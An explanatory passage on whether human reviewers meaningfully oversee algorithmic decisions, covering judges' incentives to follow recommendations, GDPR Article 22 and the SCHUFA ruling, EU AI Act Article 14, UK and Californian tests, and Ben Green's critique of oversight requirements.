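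Probability of a serious crime × blame to the judge < harm of needless detention

If a judge weighs the harm of needless detention at 1 and the blame for a serious crime at 20, she releases anyone whose probability of committing such a crime is below 5%. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame to 14, her threshold rises to about 7%. She then releases defendants between 5% and 7% because she would be blamed less, although she has learned nothing new about them.

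By the same reasoning, judges should hesitate to override a recommendation to detain, because they would bear all the blame for releasing the defendant. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, however, judges overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release. Judges must therefore have competing motives, such as a wish to avoid jailing people who have not been convicted. Albright's results fit her explanation, but judges may also follow a recommendation because it saves effort or seems to express official policy.

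Her findings matter for any attempt to measure oversight, because a judge may follow a recommendation she doesn't trust, fully aware of the contrary evidence, if doing so is safer for her career. Training her to spot errors would not help in that case, but an employer could change her incentives by protecting staff whose well-reasoned overrides turn out badly and by reviewing careless acceptances.

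### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Organisations may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

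The article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, which gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. To prevent this from becoming a formality, guidance from European data-protection regulators requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A person who routinely applies the software's result does not count. A European version of the Australian system would therefore probably make solely automated funding decisions, even though a human conducts the interview. These decisions could still be lawful if legislation authorised them and provided suitable safeguards.

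The EU's Court of Justice extended the article's reach in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method but would not disclose the weight it gave each factor, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

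The court reasoned that people could otherwise lose their protection because two companies had divided the work. The agency would say that it had not decided anything, and the lender would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. Under the ruling, Article 22 can still apply when a person makes the final decision. Whether it does depends on how much the score influences that decision, and the court set no percentage. A high rate of agreement with the score isn't conclusive, because a lender might have reached the same decisions independently.

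In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Companies could then automate more decisions, but people would keep their right to human intervention.

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the design of the system. It imposes special duties on high-risk AI, which includes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and the courts. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, the people in charge must be able to:

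- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who may legally reject a ranking but would be disciplined for doing so arguably lacks that authority.

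Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could fail, and they still followed most of its wrong directives. Article 14 also requires that people be able to override an output, but it sets no standard for how often they should catch errors. A company could satisfy much of it with clear instructions, a training course and an override button, although regulators have grounds to ask for more because oversight must be effective.

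For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's study, pairs made as many errors as individuals, but the pairs worked side by side. Checking separately could lead to fewer errors if neither person knows the other's answer, though seeing the system's match may still bias both.

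These duties do not yet apply. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Some decision software will never be covered, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Australian audit office describes the aged-care algorithm as rules-based. A similar tool in Europe might fall outside the AI Act, depending on how its developers derived the rules, but the GDPR would apply either way.

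### British and Californian tests for human involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics). British law is more permissive than the GDPR about automating decisions that do not use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about these decisions, let them object, and provide human intervention on request.

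California's privacy regulations set out a more detailed test. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant matters such as employment, housing, credit and healthcare. A business avoids that classification only if the person involved meets three conditions:

1. She knows how to interpret and use the output.
2. She reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information.
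3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of her analysis.

Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. If human involvement is insufficient, they must generally notify the people affected, explain on request how the technology works and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

| Rule | What it asks about the person | If the person's role falls short |
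|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Does the decision rest solely on automated processing? | The decision needs a legal exception and safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Can someone understand, disregard, override or reverse the output? | The developer has breached a duty for high-risk systems |
| UK Act of 2025 | Is there meaningful human involvement? | Safeguards apply, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
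| California's regulations | Can the reviewer interpret the output, does she analyse it, and may she change the decision? | Duties to notify and explain, and usually an opt-out |

California's second condition is the most demanding because it covers what the person does in each case as well as what she is allowed to do. A manager who clicks through a list of recommendations without reading the files would fail it, but one who reads every file carefully and then overrides correct recommendations would pass. A legal test of human involvement can make an organisation give someone time and authority, but finding out whether that person improves the decisions requires a comparison with independent judgements or later outcomes.

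### Can human oversight make a flawed system look acceptable?

Legal scholar and technology researcher Ben Green thinks many of these rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms, though they mostly cannot, because they struggle to judge the quality of recommendations and often override them wrongly or in a biased way.

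Green next argues that if a government believes staff will catch an algorithm's mistakes, it can justify using one that would be unacceptable on its own. The oversight makes the system look safe without fixing it. It also moves responsibility from the officials who bought the algorithm and the company that built it to the employee who accepted the algorithm's recommendation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

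The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists mistaken assumptions about human oversight in a 2025 paper on automated decisions. These broadly amount to expecting that a person assigned to oversee a system will have the knowledge, time and authority to correct it. The Joint Research Centre found that professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one, which shows how badly that expectation can fail.

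Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to explain why an algorithm suits the decision at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could reject it. This puts the burden on the institution, which can pay for tests, and spares employees from discovering the algorithm's faults one case at a time.

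In Australia, the department would have failed such a test whether or not it allowed overrides, because it has published no evidence that funding levels lead to good care. Green's argument also reveals a risk in the Senate's solution. If parliament restored the override and treated the problem as solved, assessors would become responsible for correcting an algorithm whose accuracy nobody had established. Opposition health spokeswoman Anne Ruston, who introduced the bill, has criticised the government for claiming that a qualified human is in control when the assessor cannot change the result. That claim would be only slightly more accurate if assessors could change the result but lacked the time or evidence to do so well.

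Defenders of a human check can accept much of this. Testing an algorithm beforehand shows how well it performs on average, but an applicant may have a rare disease or a recent bereavement that few of the test cases included. Someone who has met her can notice this immediately, whereas a formal review may take longer than she can wait. Suppose an algorithm makes obvious, serious mistakes in 2% of 100,000 assessments. If assessors caught only a quarter of them, 500 people would still avoid serious harm. This would be a net benefit as long as mistaken overrides did less harm to others, which an agency could monitor by reviewing a sample.

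A human check may also be worth having even when it doesn't improve accuracy. A person who loses a benefit or a job may reasonably want to explain her situation to someone who can act on it and must answer for the decision. This is a reason to give her access to an official with the authority to change the result, not just an assessor who listens sympathetically and then reads it out.
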